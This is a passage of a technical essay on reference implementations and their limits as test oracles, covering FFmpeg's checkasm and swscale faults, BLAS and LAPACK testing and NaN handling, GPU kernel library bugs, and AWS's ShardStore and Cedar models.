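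The C version came to about 1,300 lines in the May draft. The x86 version in *swscale/x86* (Haas, 2025) took about 2,500 lines, 1,756 of them in assembly, and did not yet cover every operation. Each other processor family needs its own version.

The line of C that multiplies pixels by a constant is `x[i] *= scale;`, inside a loop over 32 pixels, with similar lines for the other three channels of the picture. Anyone who knows C can check it at a glance. For contrast, here is part of an assembly routine for another conversion, in which the scaler stores green, blue and red values in three separate areas of memory, called planes. It comes from an August 2024 draft of FFmpeg's *swscale/x86/yuv2rgb*:

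```
pshufb m2, m4
movu [imageq], m2
movu [dst_bq], m0
movu [dst_rq], m1
```

The `pshufb` line rearranges the bytes of one register according to a table in another, and the reader has to find the table elsewhere in the file. The `movu` lines store the results. Two of the addresses have names that suggest blue and red, so `imageq` must be the address of the green plane. A C programmer would write one assignment for each colour. The assembly is still worth the trouble because it is faster. In *swscale/x86/yuv2rgb*, Polla timed this conversion at a width of 1,920 pixels and got 15,903.8 cycles for the C version and 3,814.3 for the assembly. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the NEON version in FFmpeg's *swscale/aarch64/yuv2rgb* is 2.7 times as fast as the C version at that width.

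Haas's C is harder to read than one would expect for a multiplication. Macros generate a separate function for each combination of channels, and each operation ends with a macro that jumps to the next one. Other macros let the compiler vectorize the loops. A reference used only in tests wouldn't need most of this, but users whose machines fall back on the C version want it to be fast. FFmpeg's C routine for averaging bytes likewise uses the OR-and-XOR formula instead of the schoolbook one. The patch also compiles the C version of the scaler with an option that lets the compiler assume infinite values never occur, so its output on such values can't define the right answer, a limit that its source code doesn't show.

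A reference implementation that users also run as a fallback is less likely to fall out of date, because the people who depend on it will complain if it breaks.

Other contributors also start with the C reference. Panyik (2025) added a test to *checkasm* for a colour conversion when only the C version existed, to prepare for assembly versions in later changes.

### Tests with no reference

FFmpeg's NEON routines of May 2026 convert five input formats into four 16-bit colour formats. For three of the inputs, the tests compare the results with those of the C version, and the NEON routines are 3.27 to 4.70 times as fast. FFmpeg had no corresponding C routine for the other two, nv12 and nv21. DROOdotFOO added tests for them in *tests/checkasm/sw_yuv2rgb* and described them as "bench-only (no correctness reference)". These tests measure speed and check registers, but don't check whether the colours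 are right.

The contributor disclosed this in the log. The summary of results is less clear because it lists 110 of 110 tests passing for this group and 7,657 of 7,657 for all of checkasm, without separating the routines that had no reference.

The existing C routine for yuv420p could serve as a reference for the NEON code. An nv12 picture holds the same values as a yuv420p picture, but it interleaves the two kinds of colour value instead of keeping them in separate planes. A test could rearrange a random nv12 picture into yuv420p, run the C routine on it, and check that the NEON code gives the same result.

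A few days later the same contributor tidied up the assembly, removing 88 lines and adding 49, and checked that the old and new source produced exactly the same machine code. The tidying therefore changed nothing for any input, including nv12, but any existing error in the nv12 colours would remain.

### Faults that checkasm did not catch

In June 2026 Yong Yu fixed a fault that left a black stripe, eight pixels wide, down the right edge of converted pictures. According to Yu (2026), in *swscale/x86/yuv2rgb*, the fault came from one line in the x86 routine that converts yuv420p into separate green, blue and red planes. The routine rounds the width up to a multiple of eight, then converts eight fewer pixels if the output row has no room for that many. To check for room, it multiplied the width by three, which is right for formats that store three colours side by side, but a single-colour plane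 needs only one byte per pixel. For a picture 600 pixels wide, the routine compared 1,800 with a row of about 600 bytes and left out the last eight pixels.

checkasm had a test for this conversion. In a copy from November 2025, FFmpeg's *sw yuv2rgb* starts a new output row every 11,520 bytes and tries widths up to 1,920. Three times 1,920 is 5,760, so the routine always had room and the faulty condition was never true. Real pictures usually have little or no gap between rows. More random pixels would not have helped, because the fault depended on the layout of the memory and not on its contents.

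The faulty line was in the C code that prepares the call to the assembly. That code is part of the fast version and has no counterpart in the reference, so someone who had read and approved only the reference would never have seen it. A careful reader of those few lines might have found the mistake, or at least learned that the routine behaves differently when rows are tightly packed and needs a test for that case.

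An older fault in the same family of routines was more serious. The FFmpeg bug report *sws_scale() writes out of buffer on ssse3 YUB->RGB conversion*, filed against version 4.4, describes a program that crashed while playing a small video. The version using SSSE3, another set of x86 vector instructions, wrote past the end of the output buffer, but the C version did not. These routines had no checkasm test until Polla (2024), in *checkasm*, added one covering three input formats, ten output formats and four widths. That test would probably have missed the fault, because it compares only the pixels inside the picture and ignores the gap after each row, where any extra bytes would land. All four widths are also multiples of eight, so the routine never has to round one up.

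Some faults are in code that checkasm does not run. Its test of Haas's new operations calls each version through checkasm's own code, not through the code that FFmpeg uses to run them on a picture. Haas fixed two faults in that FFmpeg code in May and June 2026. One made the scaler copy the wrong number of lines, so it read and wrote outside the buffer. The other came from reading a few pixels beyond the edge of the picture, which Haas had assumed to be harmless because the filter multiplies them by zero. In floating-point formats a pixel can be infinite, and zero times infinity is "not a number", which spoils the whole result. Haas has said that he plans to make checkasm use the same code as FFmpeg.

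Haas also fixed an x86 operation that wrote four bytes where it had produced only two. His instructions for reproducing the fault use a different test program, which converts whole pictures and measures how much they change. He had just added an option to that program to control the alignment of its buffers.

The tests can also contain mistakes. FFmpeg's 2026 changes include a fix for "nonsense randomization" in one test and a correction to the order of operations in another. Swinney (2022) reported in *checkasm* that a scaler test "wasn't working at all" on 64-bit Arm processors.

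### When C and assembly round differently

In February 2025 a contributor's new test for routines that convert between two video formats failed on old x86 code. Storsjö (2025), in *tests/checkasm/sw_rgb*, found that many colour values were off by one. The conversion averages pairs of colour values. The C and NEON versions drop any remainder, and the old x86 code apparently rounds up. Storsjö saw three options: accept a difference of one, make the assembly round as the C does, or delete the assembly. All three leave the C version unchanged because it is the reference, not because its rounding is better.

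A similar problem arose in 2022, when Swinney added special code to a test because the x86 results differed from the C. Storsjö (2022), in *checkasm*, suggested running the test twice, once with exactly reproducible output requested and once without. The results would have to match the C version in the first run but could be off by one in the second. This seems the better solution, because it records which outputs must be exact instead of loosening the test for everyone.

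The test that missed the black stripe is much looser. It accepts a difference of 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a routine that made every colour 3 units too bright would pass. For the 16-bit formats, where some colours have only 32 levels, it accepts a difference of 2.

### When the C version was wrong

Comparing the two versions cannot reveal a mistake that both share. Wang (2021) proposed a fix in *swscale* for a vertical line at the right edge of pictures with an odd width, such as 529 pixels. The scaler rounded the width of the colour planes incorrectly. The patch changes one line in the C version and one in the x86 version, because both had the same mistake. A programmer who writes assembly by translating the C will copy such mistakes, and checkasm will not detect them because the two versions produce the same output.

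Haas's new design had a comparable fault in the step that plans a conversion before either version runs. When a picture goes from 8 to 16 bits per colour, the scaler multiplies each value by 257. The planning step sometimes placed this multiplication after the scaler had dropped fractions. If enlarging the picture produces the value 100.5, the correct order gives 25,828 and the wrong one gives 25,700. Every version, including the C one, would carry out the faulty plan correctly. Haas fixed the fault in May 2026 and noted that it had reduced quality across a wide range of formats.

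The C code has also been wrong in routines that had no assembly version. In May 2026 Ramiro Polla corrected two C converters that ignored where the colour values were stored within each 16-bit number. The converters were presumably correct for the older formats, but FFmpeg had since added formats that store the values in the highest bits.

He also repaired a C routine that an earlier fix had broken for formats whose byte order is the opposite of the machine's. To show the fault, he converted a picture with FFmpeg and opened the result with ImageMagick, a separate image program. In his note, he warns against opening it with FFmpeg, which would make the same mistake in the other direction and cancel out the first error.

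## Reference versions in BLAS, LAPACK and deep-learning libraries

Libraries for scientific computing and machine learning use floating-point arithmetic, so their tests can rarely require the exact match that checkasm often does. Their developers still keep plain reference versions, but often test the fast versions in another way.

The Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms, or BLAS, are routines for arithmetic on vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). Netlib, an online repository of mathematical software, sorts them into three levels: operations on vectors, on a matrix and a vector, and on two matrices. LAPACK, a larger library that solves systems of equations and finds eigenvalues, calls BLAS for most of its arithmetic.

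BLAS is mainly a shared interface that fixes each routine's name and the order of its arguments, and anyone may write a library that implements it. The public reference version is plain Fortran. Anderson, Dongarra and Ostrouchov (1994), in *Installation Guide for LAPACK*, say that its routines were "written to define the basic operations" and omit the standard tricks for speeding up Fortran. Chip makers sell or give away tuned versions, such as Intel's MKL. Netlib's *BLAS Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* lists two free ones, ATLAS, which generates a library tuned to the user's machine, and OpenBLAS, which many Linux distributions include. BLIS is another free version. OpenBLAS refers its users to the reference version's documentation for what each routine does.

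The reference BLAS now comes with LAPACK, and the LAPACK developers maintain both in a public GitHub repository, where users can report faults and propose changes. LAPACK's source files list the University of Tennessee, the University of California at Berkeley, the University of Colorado Denver and the Numerical Algorithms Group, a software company, as contributors. The fast libraries have their own maintainers, so a correction to the reference reaches users of those libraries only if their maintainers adopt it.

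### Matrix multiplication in three loops

The best-known BLAS routine, GEMM, multiplies two matrices. Without its options, the plain method is:

```
for j = 1 to n
  for k = 1 to n
    for i = 1 to n
      C(i,j) = C(i,j) + A(i,k) * B(k,j)
```

Each entry of C is the sum of the products of corresponding entries in a row of A and a column of B. Anyone who has multiplied matrices by hand can check these lines.

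For matrices with 2,000 rows and columns, the last line runs 8 billion times. Each matrix takes 32 megabytes in 64-bit numbers, and the loops go through all of A once for every column of C. If A doesn't fit in the cache, the processor has to fetch 64 gigabytes from main memory for A alone. Blocking avoids most of these fetches because a tile of A stays in the cache while the program uses it for many columns of C.

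Fortran stores a matrix column by column, so the columns of a tile start 16,000 bytes apart in memory. A fast version therefore first packs the tile, copying it into one continuous block in the order the innermost code will read it. That innermost code, often in assembly, updates a small patch of C, for example 8 rows by 6 columns. It holds the patch in vector registers while it adds up many products, then writes it back to memory. Other code handles the edges when the size of the matrix is not a multiple of 8 or 6.

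Vector instructions that handle four numbers at once can make the arithmetic up to four times as fast, and reducing memory traffic saves further time. Netlib warns that on some machines the reference "may give much worse performance" than a tuned library, but gives no figure for the total gap. ATLAS's developer page *Using an optimized BLAS* warns that tests of the matrix-matrix routines can take much longer if the tester has only the reference library.

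The slowness of the reference also affects which inputs people test, since doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by eight. The test program for these routines in Netlib's *LAPACK 3.12.1* reads the matrix sizes from a short data file. The sample file in its manual page, as Arch Linux distributes it, lists sizes of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. A 9 by 9 matrix takes 648 bytes. These sizes test the code at the edges well, but they never fill a cache, so they can't test how a fast version moves from one large tile to the next.

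LAPACK's own routines are easier to test on small matrices than a tuned BLAS, which usually fixes its tile sizes in advance, because LAPACK's block size is a parameter. The 1994 sample file includes block sizes of 1, 3 and 20, and with a block size of 3 even a 16 by 16 matrix has several blocks. Anderson and colleagues advise testers whose machine has vector registers to include at least one matrix size greater than the register length, since otherwise the tests may miss important parts of the compiled code. The reference does not contain that length, so the tester needs to know it.

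Netlib's *BLAS*, a page of installation advice, recommends running the test programs on any BLAS library. If a tuned routine fails, Anderson and colleagues suggest trying its Fortran version instead.

### Testing the solution instead of its digits

A LAPACK test can put a computed answer back into the original problem. To solve a system of equations Ax = b, where A holds the coefficients and b the right-hand sides, a routine returns a list of values x. One of the tests then computes

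ratio = ‖b − Ax‖ / (‖A‖ ‖x‖ ε).

The double bars stand for a norm, a single number for the size of a vector or matrix. For a vector it can be the sum of the absolute values, and for a matrix the largest such sum in any column. The top line measures how far x is from satisfying the equations. The rounding unit ε is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. Dividing by the sizes of A and x and by ε gives a ratio of around 1 for a good solver, whatever the size or precision of the numbers. The sample files set the threshold at 20, and the program reports any ratio that reaches it.

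A small system shows why the test does not ask for the same digits as the reference:

x + y = 2
x + 1.00000024y = 2.00000024

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. But 2.00000024 is the next 32-bit floating-point number after 2, and if rounding moves it down to 2, the solution becomes x = 2, y = 0. Two correct programs that round in different places could return either answer, and a harness that compared their digits would report a large error.

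For x = 2, y = 0, the errors in the equations total 0.00000024. The divisor, 2 × 2 × 0.00000006, is also 0.00000024, so the ratio is 1 and the answer passes. For x = 1, y = 0, which rounding these numbers would not produce, the ratio is nearly 17 million.

This formula alone would let a solver return answers far from the true one. LAPACK therefore also measures the distance from the exact solution x*, which the test program knows:

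ratio = ‖x − x*‖ / (‖x*‖ κ ε).

The condition number κ measures how strongly small changes in the inputs can affect the solution. It is about 17 million in the example, so x = 2, y = 0 again gets a ratio of about 1. For a system with a condition number of 2, a threshold of 20 allows a relative error of only about 0.0000024. The tolerance adapts to the difficulty of each problem, unlike a fixed limit such as checkasm's difference of 3.

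Both formulas are checkers, as in the earlier sorting example, and neither uses a reference solver's output. A person who approves them has to read only a line of algebra, but needs enough numerical analysis to know that κ belongs in one of them.

One family of LAPACK routines produces orthogonal matrices, which represent rotations and reflections. Testing only that the output is orthogonal is not enough, because a broken routine that always returned the identity matrix would pass. Anderson and colleagues say the question is "whether or not it is the orthogonal matrix we wanted", and their tests also multiply the factors together and compare the product with the original matrix.

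They found no usable formula for checking other routines, such as those that estimate condition numbers for eigenvalue problems. In 1994 no other library had comparable code either, so the tests compare LAPACK's estimates with a file of precomputed answers. Failures can be hard to interpret. According to Netlib, some occur because the method's estimates are in rare cases too high or too low by a certain factor.

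LAPACK requires exact equality in a few places. For example, a routine must return exactly the same eigenvalues whether or not it also computes eigenvectors.

### NaN and infinity in the reference BLAS

These tests use ordinary numbers. Floating-point arithmetic also has infinity, which results from overflow, and NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as the square root of −1. Adding NaN to a number or multiplying a number by NaN gives NaN, so a NaN in the input normally reaches the output, where the user can see that something went wrong. Demmel, Dongarra and colleagues (2022) showed in *Proposed Consistent Exception Handling for the BLAS and LAPACK* that several reference routines can fail to pass on the NaN, depending on details that should not affect the result.

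| Routine | Its job | Behaviour of the reference | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISAMAX | Find the position of the largest entry, ignoring signs | Returns 3 for [0, NaN, 2] but 1 for [NaN, 0, 2] | Return the first NaN if there is one, then the first infinity |
| TRSV | Solve a triangular system | Skips multiplications by zero in one form of the problem, but not when the caller passes the same system transposed | Never skip zeros |
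| GER | Add a multiple of the product of two vectors, x and y, to a matrix | Skips zeros in y but not in x | Skip only if the multiplier is zero |
| SYR | Do the same for a symmetric matrix | Can give different numbers depending on which half of the matrix the caller updates | Skip only if the multiplier is zero |

ISAMAX mishandles NaN because it replaces its current largest value only if the next one is greater, and that comparison is always false when either value is NaN. It therefore always chooses a NaN in the first position and never chooses one in a later position.

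The faults can combine. Demmel and colleagues give a system of two equations with a NaN among the coefficients:

x₁ = 0
NaN·x₁ + 2x₂ = 1

LAPACK's routine SGESV, in its original non-recursive version, handles it as follows:

1. ISAMAX compares 1 with NaN to choose the row to start from, and picks the first row.
2. GER should replace the coefficient 2 by 2 − NaN × 0, which is NaN. It sees the zero, skips the multiplication and leaves the 2 in place.
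3. TRSV skips the same kind of multiplication on the right-hand side.
4. The routine returns x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0.5, with no sign of a NaN.

If the NaN stands for an unrecorded finite number, this answer is correct, because x₁ is zero. If it stands for an infinity or an earlier failure in the program, the user has lost the only warning. LAPACK 3.6.0 introduced a recursive version that performs the second step with GEMM, which is more likely to return NaN, so two versions of the same library can return different results for this input.

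Skipping zeros is a small optimization in code meant to define the operation. A reader who saw the test for zero before a multiplication would probably think it harmless, as it is for finite numbers. Intel's MKL does not skip zeros in the related routine TRSM, and Matlab returns NaN for the examples Demmel and colleagues tried with TRSV. A test harness that included NaN inputs and required agreement with the reference would reject the versions that preserve the NaN warning.

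Other omissions are deliberate. GEMM computes C = αAB + βC, and when β is zero the reference does not read the old C, so any NaN in it is not carried into the result. Callers expect this, and the proposal keeps it. The rule matters because a program may pass uninitialized memory, which can contain anything.

The proposal would correct the reference, supply new tests and encourage vendors to follow. It does not require exact agreement, since an exception may appear as either infinity or NaN as long as it appears somewhere in the result. For testing, Demmel and colleagues suggest inserting NaN and infinity in the middle of a calculation, even where they would not normally arise, much as the Logic Fuzzer introduces disturbances inside a processor core.

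Correcting the reference requires a decision about what NaN means. Under an earlier proposal, ISAMAX would return the largest entry that is not NaN, treating NaN as missing data, as Matlab and R do. In the surveys by Demmel and colleagues, 67% of respondents called exception handling important or very important, but they disagreed about the behaviour they wanted. Some wanted as little change as possible because they had so much existing code.

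### Reference kernels for neural networks

Deep-learning libraries do their heavy arithmetic in small routines called kernels. TensorFlow Lite, Google's library for running neural networks on phones, keeps plain C++ kernels in a directory named "reference" and fast ones in another named "optimized". Developers can use the plain kernels on hardware that has no fast ones, much as FFmpeg falls back on its C routines. ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, comes with a reference evaluator that runs a model one operation at a time in Python. It is useful for checking the faster programs that run ONNX models.

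Kernels for graphics processors (GPUs) depend on more conditions than most, including data shape, number format and chip model. In *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems*, Gao, Bi and colleagues (2026) examined faults that users and developers had reported in seven open-source libraries. They collected 9,099 reports from GitHub, kept 3,181 closed reports of concrete failures, and sampled 300 of these in proportion to each library's share.

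Users got wrong results in 53 of the 300 cases. In the other 247, the library failed to install or compile, crashed, hung or ran slowly. Comparison with a reference helps mainly with the 53, since most of the other failures are obvious and a slow kernel still returns the right numbers. In one case, FlashAttention's throughput fell from about 370 to 219 trillion operations a second when a user changed one model dimension from 128 to 132. The sample probably understates the share of silent errors, because it contains only faults that somebody noticed and reported, and the team replaced reports whose cause remained unclear.

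FlashAttention computes attention, the step in a language model that combines information from different positions in the text. In one of its reports, the kernel's output matched the reference, but its gradients, which training uses to adjust the model, were badly wrong. A test that compared only the output would have missed the fault, which occurred because the program had not saved the list of active blocks between the output and gradient calculations.

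In another reported bug, xFormers stored the number of remaining columns in a signed 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Attention over longer sequences therefore returned NaN, and one image decoder that used it could produce black pictures. The fix included regression tests on oversized inputs. A tester working only from a reference without the 16-bit counter would have no reason to try a length of 32,768, though one who read the fast code might have noticed the variable's type.

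### When the low-precision reference was wrong

Gao and colleagues list differential testing among five useful ways to test GPU kernels, but warn that the reference needs checking too. They cite a 2023 FlashAttention report in which a user compared the kernel with a reference calculation in FP16, a 16-bit number format, and found errors in a few gradient values. The two agreed when the reference ran in FP32, the 32-bit format, so the rounding error was in the reference.

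FP16 holds 11 binary digits, so above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers. A program that repeatedly adds 1 to a total in FP16 gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down. A simple reference that stores every intermediate result in FP16 can lose accuracy this way. Later versions of FlashAttention keep some intermediate results in FP32 even when the inputs are FP16, and the 2023 version may have done the same. If so, the fast kernel would be more accurate than a plain program that computes the textbook formula in FP16.

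Rerunning the reference at higher precision can often resolve a disagreement between two versions of a numerical kernel, because the intended formula is clear. When Spike and Sail disagreed, by contrast, someone had to read the RISC-V standard.

The opposite adjustment explained a discrepancy in CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix kernels. Its multiplication of sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, gave results that differed substantially from those of an ordinary FP32 multiplication. The maintainer explained that the fast kernel converted its inputs to TF32, a format with fewer digits. When the user ran the reference in TF32 as well, the outputs agreed. This identified the cause but did not make the result more accurate, and a user who asked for FP32 could reasonably call the conversion a fault. Whether the kernel is wrong depends on the precision the library promised, which cannot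 be determined from either program's output.

Rounding inside the fast kernel can also cause training to fail. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces failures with flash attention to numerical errors in BF16, a 16-bit format with only 8 binary digits of precision, in which a running total of ones gets stuck at 256. It names the rounding of each sum as one of the main sources of error. Although each sum was rounded to the nearest value, the errors were biased and did not cancel out. Training repeats the calculation many thousands of times, so a harness that compares one call at a time, with a tolerance wide enough for BF16, could accept every call and still miss the problem.

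## Amazon's S3 storage node and Cedar policy language

A harness can compare a matrix routine or a GPU kernel with its reference one call at a time, because each call takes some numbers and returns others. A storage system is harder to specify because the right answer to a read depends on the writes that came before it. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, have published detailed accounts of two references for larger software. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes ShardStore, a program that keeps customers' data on disk. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a language for writing rules about who may do what.

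### A hash table as the specification of a disk index

Amazon S3 stores files for its customers' applications. It divides the data into shards and keeps copies of each shard on several machines. ShardStore is the software that runs on these machines. Its small interface lets other programs put a value under a key, get it back or delete it. The code behind the interface came to 44,048 lines of Rust in 2021, when ShardStore already held hundreds of petabytes.

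Much of the complexity comes from the disk. ShardStore appends new data to large regions of the disk called extents and cannot overwrite what is already there, so deleting a shard leaves a hole. A background task called reclamation recovers the space by copying the data still in use to another extent and resetting the old one. The index that records where each shard is stored is a log-structured merge tree, which collects new entries in memory, writes them to disk in batches and merges the batches later. The index also occupies extents, so reclamation has to move parts of it too.

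The reference model for this index is an in-memory hash table with no extents, batches or reclamation. ShardStore's reference models total 450 lines, about 1% of the size of the production code.

### One sequence of operations on both

The harness generates a random list of operations and applies each one to both the real index and the hash table. It compares the two results, then checks that both hold the same keys and values. Here is a short sequence of the kind it might generate, with small numbers for the shards and their locations:

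| Operation | Hash table afterwards | What the real index does |
|---|---|---|
| Put(5, 80) | 5→80 | Adds an entry in memory |
| Put(9, 31) | 5→80, 9→31 | Adds another |
| Reboot | No change | Writes both entries to disk, shuts down and starts again |
| Put(5, 12) | 5→12, 9→31 | Adds a newer entry for 5; the old one stays on disk |
| Reclaim | No change | Moves live data to another extent and updates the pointers |
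| Get(5) | No change; returns 12 | Has to find the newer entry, not the older one |

Reboot and Reclaim leave the hash table unchanged because they should have no effect that a user can see. If reclamation lost the entry for shard 9, the harness would report the error immediately, even though no operation in the list reads that shard. A reader can tell that the last result should be 12 without knowing how the tree works.

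Purely random operations would test very little, because a Get with a random key would almost never request a shard that exists. The harness therefore chooses keys from earlier Puts more often. It also chooses more sizes close to that of a disk page, because such sizes had often caused bugs. Bornholt and colleagues tried copying the mix of sizes and reads in real customer traffic, but this made no difference. They now bias the choice only where they have measured a benefit, since bias builds the tester's assumptions into the test. They run tens of millions of test sequences before each deployment.

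When a sequence fails, the tool shortens it. In one case, it reduced a sequence of 61 operations, including nine crashes and 226 kilobytes of writes, to six operations, including one crash and two bytes of writes. Shortening only works if a sequence gives the same result every time, so the team had to control every source of randomness, including Rust's standard hash table, which lists its entries in a different order on each run.

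### Crashes and simultaneous operations

The reference hash table keeps every write, but a real machine that loses power may lose writes that had not reached the disk. Strict comparison would flag every such loss as a fault, so the team weakened the rule. Each write to ShardStore returns an object that can be used to check whether the write is safely on disk. If that check succeeded before a crash, the index must return the same value as the hash table afterwards, unless a later write replaced it. Writes not confirmed before the crash may be lost.

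ShardStore could satisfy that rule by never reporting any write as safe, so a further rule requires every write to be reported as safe after an orderly shutdown. The check after a crash still depends partly on what ShardStore reports about itself, just as RISC-V references depend on a core for its cycle count. Bornholt and colleagues acknowledge that the rules don't catch a ShardStore that waits longer than necessary before reporting a write as safe.

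The crash tests found a fault that could make ShardStore discard data it had already reported as safe. ShardStore marks the start of each block of data with two fixed bytes and a random identifier, and repeats the identifier at the end. If the last bytes of a block spill onto a second disk page, a crash can lose that page but keep the first. After the restart, ShardStore writes a new block from the beginning of the lost page, putting its two fixed bytes where the end of the old identifier should be. If those bytes happen to match the missing ones, reclamation treats the damaged block as complete, skips past the start of the new block and discards the new block.

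A developer found this fault on their own machine before submitting the change for review. It occurs only with a particular size, a particular crash and a coincidence in a random number, and a reviewer seems unlikely to have thought of all three. The harness's bias toward sizes near the page size probably helped it find the fault.

The team also makes the simulated disk fail during tests. After a failure, ShardStore may return nothing for a key, but it must never return the wrong data.

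Simultaneous operations pose a different problem because several answers can be right. If shard 5 points to 80 and one client changes it to 12 while another reads it, the reader may get either number. The team requires that the simple model give the same answers when it runs the operations one at a time, in some order consistent with their timing. To test this, the team has to control when the processor switches between threads, the parts of a program that run at the same time. The tool Loom tries every possible order of thread steps for small pieces of code. Larger tests can have over a million steps, so the team wrote Shuttle, which tries random orders.

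The published example of a Loom test is simpler than this rule and uses no hash table. One thread writes values and reads them back while a second runs reclamation and a third merges the index. The test exposed a fault that occurred when reclamation ran after merging had written a new block but before merging had recorded a pointer to it. Reclamation found no pointer, so it dropped the block as garbage, and the newest index entries were lost.

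Bornholt and colleagues do not test crashes during simultaneous operations, because they found no effective way to automate it.

### Sixteen faults, including two in the models

The checks kept 16 faults out of production: five in ordinary operation, five involving crashes and six involving simultaneous operations. The count covers only faults that reached the shared test system, and developers reported catching more on their own machines.

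Two of the 16 faults were in the reference models, both in the model of the component that stores blocks of data. In one, the model did not update correctly after a crash during reclamation. In the other, it could give two blocks the same address, although other code assumed that addresses were unique. Per line, the models had about 14 times as many of these faults as the production code. That ratio deserves little weight because the counts are small and the harness constantly exercises every line of a short model, which makes faults there easier to find. The faults do show that 450 lines written for clarity can still be wrong, including in the code that handles crashes.

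The test harnesses, at 8,422 lines, are much longer than the models they use. They contain the rules about crashes and disk failures, so someone who reads only the hash table sees only part of the specification.

The team knew of one bug that the harness should have caught but missed. An engineer had added a cache, an in-memory store of recently used data, to one component. Every test made the cache so large that it nearly always held the data, so the tests seldom ran the code for fetching data from elsewhere. A later change introduced a bug in that code, which a reviewer found. The tests also found it once the team made the cache smaller. The hash table has no cache, so engineers could not have learned from reading it that the tests needed a smaller one. The team has since added coverage measurements.

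The models also leave out whole areas. In 2021 the team was still working on the code that interprets S3's messages and routes requests, and some administrative operations had no complete model. The harness does not test full disks, because it cannot distinguish a bug that wastes space from a test that writes too much.

### How ShardStore's models stay current

Two specialists in formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking software) spent nine months on the first models and harnesses, and a third joined for three months. They began with modelling languages and planned to build tools to check the Rust code against the models. After discussing maintenance with the engineers, they decided to write the models in Rust, inside the same code base.

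The engineers also use the models as mocks, which are simple stand-ins for a component when testing other components. Tests of ShardStore's outer interface run on the hash table that models the index instead of on the real index. An engineer who adds a feature to the index often has to add it to the hash table too, so that the new tests work. Using the model as a mock keeps its features up to date, but the random comparison is still needed to check that it behaves correctly. After seeing the faults that the first model exposed, the engineers encouraged the specialists to let failed checks block releases.

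By the time of the paper, people without a background in formal methods had last edited only 18% of the lines in the models and harnesses, but Bornholt and colleagues report that the engineers were by then making almost all the updates to the models. Four engineers had written new tests for simultaneous operations, and reviewers routinely asked whether new code needed one.

Little has been published about ShardStore since. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025) still presents it as the company's most notable use of such methods but gives no newer information on fault counts or who maintains the models. It also describes a related practice, in which AWS engineers model the designs of whole distributed systems in a language called P. Since 2023, a tool called PObserve has checked logs from running systems, including those in production, against these models. This can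 expose differences between design and code that no test triggered, but only after they have occurred.

The survey also describes using an existing system as the reference. To test a version of the Aurora database that spreads its data over many machines, engineers generate random queries and compare its answers with those of the ordinary version. The ordinary database is a good oracle, but it is far too large for anyone to read in place of the new code.

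### Cedar's model in a proof language

Cedar policies permit or forbid actions. In the sample application, a to-do list, one policy lets people do anything with a list they own, and another forbids interns from creating lists. The part of Cedar that decides on requests is the authorizer. The central lines of its model are:

```
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty
then { decision := .allow, ... }
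else { decision := .deny, ... }
```

Here `forbids` and `permits` are the forbid and permit policies that apply to the request. Cedar allows the request if no forbid policy applies and at least one permit policy does.

The team wrote the model in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems about their programs. A separate part, the evaluator, works out whether a policy's conditions hold. The validator examines policies in advance, to catch mistakes such as comparing a name with a number. Disselkoen and colleagues proved seven properties of these models:

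- If any forbid policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If no permit policy applies, Cedar denies the request.
- If Cedar allows a request, at least one permit policy applied.
- The order of the policies and any duplicates make no difference.
- Cedar can save time by examining only the policies that might matter to a request, and the decision will be the same.
- If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating it never causes a type error.
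- Every function finishes.

The sixth theorem is the most useful to someone who has to approve the model. The validator's model has 532 lines, and the theorem is one sentence. The proof is 4,686 lines long and, according to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* (2024), took 18 person-days. Nobody has to read it, because Lean checks all the proofs and compiles the models in 185 seconds. Lean's *Test "cedar"* lists other independent checkers that accept the same proofs, the fastest in about 10 seconds.

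The seven properties do not replace the model, because an authorizer that denied every request, with a validator that rejected every policy, would satisfy all of them. LAPACK's testers faced a similar problem with a routine that always returns the identity matrix. Someone still has to read the model to check that Cedar allows what it should.

### Comparing the model with the Rust code

The proofs apply only to the Lean model, but applications run a separate version written in Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues decided against deploying the Lean program, which Lean compiles through C, because few programmers know Lean, it lacks many libraries, and engineers would have to trace failures through machine-written C. Tools for proving properties of Rust code directly could not yet handle enough of the language. The team therefore compares the two versions by random testing.

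| Size in lines | ShardStore (2021) | Cedar (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference models | 450 | 1,673 |
| Production code | 44,048 | 15,693 |
| Ordinary tests | 19,540 | 20,458 |
| Proofs about the models | Early experiments | 5,714 |

Disselkoen and colleagues call the models an order of magnitude smaller than the Rust code. Their total for the Rust code includes 4,114 lines for the parser, which reads the text of a policy and has no model. For the parts that do have models, the Rust code is about seven times as long, by their figures.

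In the Cedar team's tests, the Lean reference authorizer took a median of 6 microseconds, compared with 10 for the Rust one. Butterley (2025) guessed in an online discussion, *Mysterious quote suggests that Lean is faster than Rust*, that the Rust code does more work per request. That fits the paper, which attributes part of the difference in code size to optimizations and helpful error messages.

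The team found 25 faults by three methods:

| Method | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempting the proofs | 4 | The validator could run forever on certain inputs |
| Comparing Rust with the model | 10 | The Rust code rejected some valid policies |
| Testing a property of the Rust code alone | 11 | Comments disappeared when Cedar reformatted a policy |

Of the ten disagreements with the model, Disselkoen and colleagues attribute three to the Rust side and one to the model, which rejected a valid internet address. One of the Rust errors was in an outside package for reading internet addresses, which the team later replaced with its own code. They describe the other six only as differences. For example, the two versions measured the length of a string differently. An "é" typed as an "e" plus a separate accent is three bytes, two code points (the units of the Unicode standard) or one visible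 character. Nobody had settled which measure to use, so neither version was clearly wrong. The team dropped the feature before release because it would have confused users.

Finding the 11 faults in the last row did not require a model. To test the parser, the harness prints a random policy as text, reads it back and checks that the result is the same policy.

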